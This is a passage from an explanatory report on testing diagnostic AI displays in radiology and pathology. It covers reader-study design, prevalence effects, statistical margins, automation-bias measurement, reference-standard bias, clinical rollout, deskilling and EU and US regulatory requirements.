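A prompt that appears only when a radiologist rejects the AI's result would have become much rarer over those two years. Radiologists who accepted everything would almost never have seen it, although they may have needed it most. The software should therefore also show prompts for some accepted results, and the hospital should review what triggers them as the disagreement rate changes.

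## Testing the interface with readers and in clinical use

Nobody has tested the three prompts for the chest X-ray, so a hospital that wants to use one has to test whether it helps. The usual method is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several clinicians interpret the same large set of images with and without the tool. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a reader study when clinicians have to interpret a device's output. But comparing AI with no AI doesn't show which parts of the screen are useful.

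### Changing one thing at a time

To test whether adding a probability to the AI's label improves diagnosis, a hospital needs three conditions: no AI, the label alone, and the label with the probability. The images and the AI's results stay the same throughout, so any difference between the two AI conditions comes from the probability.

A fixed order would let practice distort this comparison, as it may have done in Pesapane's heatmap experiment. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four conditions. The condition with boxes around suspicious areas always came last, because the boxes would have shown the radiologists where to look in later sessions. This was a sensible precaution, but it means that practice could explain any advantage of the boxes here too.

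Counterbalancing solves this by giving different readers the conditions in a different order. *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia* describes a simple version with 119 heart scans and two groups of three readers. One group read the first 60 scans with a coloured overlay and the other 59 without it, while the other group did the reverse. They swapped after at least two weeks. With three conditions, the hospital needs three groups:

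| Readers | Cases 1–80 | Cases 81–160 | Cases 161–240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No AI | Label | Label and probability |
| Group B | Label | Label and probability | No AI |
| Group C | Label and probability | No AI | Label |

In each later session, every group's conditions move one column to the right. After three sessions, each reader has seen every case in every condition.

Sessions must be separated by a washout, a gap long enough for readers to forget individual images. About a month is common. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 reader studies and found gaps of one week to six months. Four studies had no gap, and another four did not report how they dealt with readers' memory of the images.

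Readers also need practice with the display before the study starts, or they will still be learning to use it while the researchers measure their accuracy. The practice cases should include some AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the researchers showed readers five examples beforehand, all correct AI findings, partly to build trust. Readers prepared this way may accept more false findings than those who have seen the AI fail.

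### A second look without the AI

In many of the experiments described earlier, some of the improvement with the AI may have come simply from looking again. To measure this, some readers should take their second look without the AI. Then

effect of the AI = change with the AI − change without it.

If accuracy rises from 70% to 75% with the AI and from 70% to 73% without it, the AI accounts for only two of the five percentage points gained.

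Control readers should have everything the other readers have except the AI. Cîrlig and colleagues caution that their mammography residents, who could see their own first answers, were reassessing cases rather than reading them independently. A suitable control group would also have seen its own first answers. In a test of a reflective prompt, control readers should get a pause of the same length without a question, because the pause alone might help.

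### Prevalence and the AI's error rate

In the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, about half of the patients had cancer on average. Enriching a case set with extra cancers can make a display look better than it would be in practice. Suppose a new display raises sensitivity from 80% to 86% and lowers specificity from 95% to 93%:

| Per 10,000 mammograms | Test set, 50% with cancer | Screening, 0.8% with cancer |
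|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers found | 300 | 5 |
| Extra healthy women recalled | 100 | 198 |
| Change in accuracy | +2.0 points | −1.9 points |
| Share of recalled women who have cancer | 92% | 9% |

An evaluator can recalculate the results for the real prevalence, but readers also behave differently when disease is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a screening service over nine months, keeping cancers at about 1% of all cases. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory.

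The two settings also differed in other ways, although radiologists would presumably try at least as hard with patients they believed were real. If readers miss fewer cancers in the laboratory, the AI has fewer to help them find. A laboratory study could therefore understate how much the AI helps readers find cancers they would otherwise miss, while overstating its effect on accuracy.

Researchers disagree about whether to tell readers how common the disease is in the study set. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* recommends against it. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, which used 129 malignant and 129 benign lesions, the researchers told readers so that they would not apply the wrong threshold. Readers need this information if the study measures calibration, as noted earlier.

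An unrealistic AI error rate can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose a warning raises clinicians' accuracy by 15 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 3 points when the AI is right. If the researchers plant errors in 30% of the AI's results, the warning appears to raise accuracy by 0.3 × 15 − 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 points. With an AI that is wrong in 5% of cases, the same warning lowers accuracy by 2.1 points. The warning helps only if the AI is wrong in more than one in six cases.

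Reweighting the results corrects that calculation, but it doesn't correct for how readers respond to frequent errors. A reader who sees the AI fail in one case out of three will probably check it more carefully than a reader who sees it fail in one out of 20. The mammography experiment that altered 30% of the AI's grades may therefore have overstated how well radiologists would resist errors in practice.

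Testing at a realistic error rate requires many more cases. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a study needs about 800 cases to include 40 errors. A hospital could run the main study at the natural rate and add a separate block with more errors at the end, so that it can't affect clinicians' trust in the AI during the main study. The errors in this block should be real mistakes from the AI's past results, so that clinicians see the heatmap and confidence that the AI produced when it made them.

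### Treating readers and cases as samples

A hospital wants to know how a display will affect future patients and all its clinicians, not just those in the study, so the analysis has to allow for chance in the selection of both patients and clinicians. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026) reports a test in which three physicians read 116 sets of bone X-rays. The researchers calculated the margin of error by repeatedly resampling the cases while keeping the same three physicians, and they acknowledge that their result applies only to those three.

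If every reader reads every case in both conditions, the uncertainty in the display's average effect is roughly

variance = *r*²/*R* + *c*²/*C* + *e*²/(*R* × *C*),

where *R* is the number of readers and *C* the number of cases. The effect varies between readers with a standard deviation of *r* and between cases with a standard deviation of *c*, and *e* covers the remaining variation. The margin of error is about twice the square root of the variance. Here are some invented values, with *r* = 6 points, *c* = 20 and *e* = 40:

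| Study | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 6 readers, 160 cases | ±6.2 points |
| 6 readers, 320 cases | ±5.6 points |
| 12 readers, 160 cases | ±4.9 points |
| 6 readers, 160 cases, ignoring differences between readers | ±4.0 points |

The first row is close to the typical study in the review by Zhao and colleagues, whose studies had a median of 5.5 readers and about 160 images. In that row, doubling the readers helps more than doubling the cases. The last row is misleadingly precise, because a gain of 5 points would look statistically significant even though it could depend on which six people took part.

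Evaluators can also use a mixed-effects model, which estimates the effect of the display while allowing readers to differ in skill and cases in difficulty. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) used one for 32 clinicians who each judged 25 patients' voices. A further check allowed the effect of the AI to vary between clinicians. Evaluators should allow for this variation from the start, because some readers may benefit while others get worse.

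### What to measure

A report on a display should include at least these outcomes:

1. Joint accuracy, separately for cases the AI got right and wrong, together with the accuracy of the AI alone.
2. The number of diagnoses that clinicians changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
3. Clinicians' calibration before and after they see the AI's result.
4. The time per case, including any extra tests or second opinions.
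5. Net benefit at a stated threshold, which weighs missed disease against false alarms.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI. Only 36 reported the accuracy of the AI alone. The other 31 can't show whether the clinician and AI together did better than either alone (complementarity).

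In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (Ziegner, Pape and colleagues, 2025), three residents assessed 1,672 consecutive X-ray examinations of injured children, first alone and then with an AI that drew boxes around possible fractures. With the AI, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and abandoned a right one in 1.5%. Their accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.1%. The AI alone reached 87%, so the residents and the AI together were slightly more accurate than either alone (complementarity).

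The display may have helped raise the residents' specificity from 90.7% to 92.4%, even though the AI's own specificity was only 83%. The software put a question mark on findings with low confidence, including 90% of its false alarms. But no group saw the boxes without question marks, and no group took a second look without the AI, so either the question marks or the second look could explain part of the gain.

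Net benefit puts both kinds of error on one scale. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, give the standard formula:

net benefit = true positives/*N* − false positives/*N* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

*N* is the number of patients, and *p* is the lowest probability of disease at which the clinician would act. If a screening programme accepts 50 unnecessary recalls to find one more cancer, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1/50 and *p* is about 2%. These are invented results for 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer:

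| | Cancers found | Unnecessary recalls | Accuracy | Net benefit per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | 300 | 96.8% | 60 − 300/50 = 54.0 |
| Display A | 64 | 420 | 95.6% | 64 − 420/50 = 55.6 |
| Display B | 61 | 240 | 97.4% | 61 − 240/50 = 56.2 |

Display A has the lowest accuracy but is better than no AI, because finding four more cancers outweighs 120 unnecessary recalls. Display B is slightly better than A, although it finds fewer cancers. A programme that accepted 100 unnecessary recalls for each extra cancer found would prefer A, so a report has to state its threshold.

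### Why trust ratings are not enough

Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust, and 41 of those used self-ratings. These ratings are easy to collect, but an average rating can't show whether a display increased trust in the AI's correct results and reduced it in the wrong ones, as a good display should. In the meal experiment, people who trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

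Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses can mislead in the same way. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues in Munich, in which five radiologists read chest X-rays from 1,200 consecutive patients without AI and with each of four commercial systems. Four of the five felt more confident with AI, so a questionnaire would have made the systems look successful. Three also read faster, by 6 to 17 seconds per case. But none of the systems consistently improved accuracy, and some combinations of radiologist and system produced more false alarms for some findings.

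### A wrong label on lung tissue slides

Guo and colleagues ran a crossover trial whose results depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Half used the AI in the first round and half in the second. The screen showed only the AI's label, with no confidence figure. With AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and the median time fell from 95 seconds to 76.

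The AI's label was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings with AI:

| Final diagnosis with a wrong AI label on screen | Readings |
|---|---|
| Matched the wrong label, and the unaided diagnosis was also wrong | 81 |
| Matched the wrong label, but the unaided diagnosis was right | 12 |
| Right | 26 |
| Wrong in some other way | 1 |

When the AI's label was wrong, the final diagnosis matched it in 93 of 120 readings, or 77.5%. This rate overstates automation bias, because in 81 of the 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Guo and colleagues count the other 12 as harm from the AI. Those 12 are only 0.2% of all readings, but in most readings the label was correct and could not have misled anyone.

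The rate of automation bias should cover only readings where the AI was wrong and the pathologist was right without it. The published totals allow an estimate. Pathologists using AI were right in about 4,827 readings. These include 4,327 in which both the AI and the unaided diagnosis were right, and 477 in which the unaided diagnosis was wrong. In the remaining 23 or so, pathologists kept a correct diagnosis despite a wrong AI label. In another 12, they replaced a correct diagnosis with the wrong label, which gives a rate of about 12 in 35, or roughly a third.

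Judging by the same totals, under-reliance seems to have caused far more errors than over-reliance. The AI was right and the unaided pathologist wrong in about 800 readings, and the final diagnosis was still wrong in about 325 of them. Since all eight pathologists saw the same labels, the 120 readings with a wrong AI label must come from 15 cases. The AI alone was therefore right on 643 of 658 cases, or 97.7%, six percentage points higher than the pathologists with AI.

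Even the 12 changes are uncertain, because the two diagnoses came from different sessions. In 20 other readings, a pathologist was right without AI and wrong with it. The label on the screen was correct in at least 19 of those, so a misleading label can't explain those errors. Pathologists sometimes give different answers to the same case on different days, and a second reading without AI would have shown how often.

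The trial's main confidence interval is probably also too narrow. The analysis paired each pathologist's two readings of a case, but treated the 5,264 pairs as independent even though each pathologist contributed 658 pairs and each case contributed eight. Agreement between pathologists rose considerably, but this is weak evidence of better diagnosis, because seeing the same label can lead all eight to the same wrong answer.

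### When the reference standard favours the AI

All these counts depend on knowing the right diagnosis. If experts see the AI's output while they set the reference standard, they may adopt some of its mistakes. For example, if an AI is wrong on 20 of 100 X-rays and the experts accept five of those errors as correct, its measured accuracy rises from 80% to 85%. A clinician who copied the AI every time would also score 85%, while one who diagnosed all 100 patients correctly would score only 95%.

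An AI trained on labels from the same source as the reference standard can raise a similar problem, even if no AI helped make the labels. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, studied this with 51 Hungarian high-school students, who judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis. The AI had learned from other X-rays in the same public collection. The researchers chose the images so that the AI disagreed with the collection's labels on 30% of them.

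They scored the students' answers against those labels, then against a new panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents who had not seen the labels or the AI's results. The panel could not classify 23 of the 50 images as clearly healthy or arthritic. In this table, an odds ratio above 1 means that students did better with the AI:

| Images and reference standard | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
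| All 50, original labels | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| 27 clear images, original labels | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| 27 clear images, panel | 1.16 | 0.178 |
| 23 unclear images, original labels | 1.37 | below 0.001 |
| All 50, panel, unclear images counted as healthy | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| All 50, panel, unclear images counted as arthritic | 1.11 | 0.271 |

The AI's apparent benefit came mostly from images that the panel couldn't classify. On those, the AI moved students towards the collection's label, which may have been wrong.

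Baltay and colleagues conclude only that the apparent benefit depended on which experts set the standard, because the experiment doesn't prove that the original labels were worse. The panel members often disagreed with each other before they discussed the images, and they may have graded more severely than the original experts. Where the panel's labels differed from the original ones, the AI did not agree with the original labels unusually often.

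Leaving out unclear cases can also make an AI look more accurate than it is. In another part of their research, Guo and colleagues tested their AI on 250 consecutive lung biopsies and reported an AUC of 0.992 for telling benign from malignant. They had excluded another 136 biopsy patients because they could not establish a definite diagnosis. These were probably among the hardest cases, and pathologists would still have to diagnose them in practice.

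An evaluator should establish the correct diagnosis by biopsy or follow-up where possible, and otherwise by a panel that sees neither the AI's output nor the readers' answers. The evaluator should report how often the panel members agreed and give results both with and without the unclear cases.

### Moving into the clinic

A hospital can introduce the display in stages:

| Stage | Who sees the AI's result | What the hospital can measure |
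|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody treating the patient | The AI's accuracy and calibration on local patients |
| Early live use | A small group of clinicians | Errors, delays and reasons for rejecting advice |
| Comparative trial | Clinicians in one of two randomised groups | The effect on diagnoses and patients |
| Routine use | All clinicians | Changes in the AI, in reliance and in unaided skill |

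Researchers have reporting guidelines for some of these stages. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that DECIDE-AI covers early live use, including safety and human factors, while SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans and CONSORT-AI covers trial results. According to *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, the DECIDE-AI checklist has 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones. The items include the intended users and how the AI will fit into patients' care. None of these guidelines sets a standard that a display has to meet.

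Silent running can reveal a problem before it affects patients. Guo and colleagues ran their AI on new patients without showing pathologists the results. The AUC for predicting whether cancer had spread to the lymph nodes fell from 0.975 in earlier tests to 0.849, and the AI wrongly flagged 95 of the 300 patients who had no such spread. They followed DECIDE-AI, but they could not study how clinicians would respond to the AI because none used it at this stage.

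The silent stage also provides local cases for recalibrating and checking the displayed probabilities. But recalibration would not have solved the lymph node problem, because it does little to improve discrimination. When discrimination is poor, the hospital may have to leave the result off the screen.

Once clinicians use the display, the software should log each case where the clinician and the AI disagree, including what the screen showed, the software version, the clinician's first and final diagnoses, her reason and the eventual outcome. DECIDE-AI also recommends that researchers report how often users departed from the AI's advice and why. The log misses cases where the clinician and the AI make the same error, as does a prompt triggered by disagreement, so the hospital should also review a random sample of cases where they agree.

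Some outcomes will be missing from the log. If a radiologist rejects an AI mark and the woman has no biopsy, the hospital may not learn whether she had cancer until the next screening round. Counting only cases with a biopsy would leave out most of the AI marks that radiologists rejected, including some that correctly marked a cancer. The hospital has to wait for later diagnoses and link them to the log.

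### Testing skill without the AI

Clinicians who work with AI every day may get worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to find polyps. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The share in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648.

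Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. After AI was introduced, the patients examined without it may have differed from those examined with it, and the endoscopists' workload or routines may have changed. The result is a good reason to measure unaided skill, but it is a weak basis for predicting how much skill a radiologist would lose.

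A hospital can get better evidence by recording unaided performance before introducing the AI and switching the AI off for randomly chosen sessions afterward. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period, so this method would assess a department more reliably than it would assess an individual clinician.

Switching the AI off may be hard to justify if it clearly helps patients. Radiology departments could instead add old cases with known outcomes to the normal workload, as Evans and colleagues did. They suggested using this method for routine quality checks. The software would have to keep reports on these cases out of real patients' records.

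### What EU and US rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Those people must also be able to interpret the output correctly and to disregard or override it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require proof that a display reduces automation bias, or a separate explanation for each diagnosis.

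These duties do not apply yet. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through medical device law, so manufacturers should check which rules will apply to them.

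In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but not software that analyses medical images. To qualify, software must also let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. A classifier for mammograms therefore remains a medical device however clearly it shows the basis for its results. The FDA published guidance on the exemption in September 2022 and revised it in January 2026.

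The FDA has published guiding principles on transparency for devices that do need its approval. Strong and colleagues note that one principle concerns the performance of the human and AI team, but the principles are not binding. A manufacturer may still have to provide a reader study. The FDA can accept a study whose case set is enriched with diseased cases, even though clinicians may behave differently when disease is rare.
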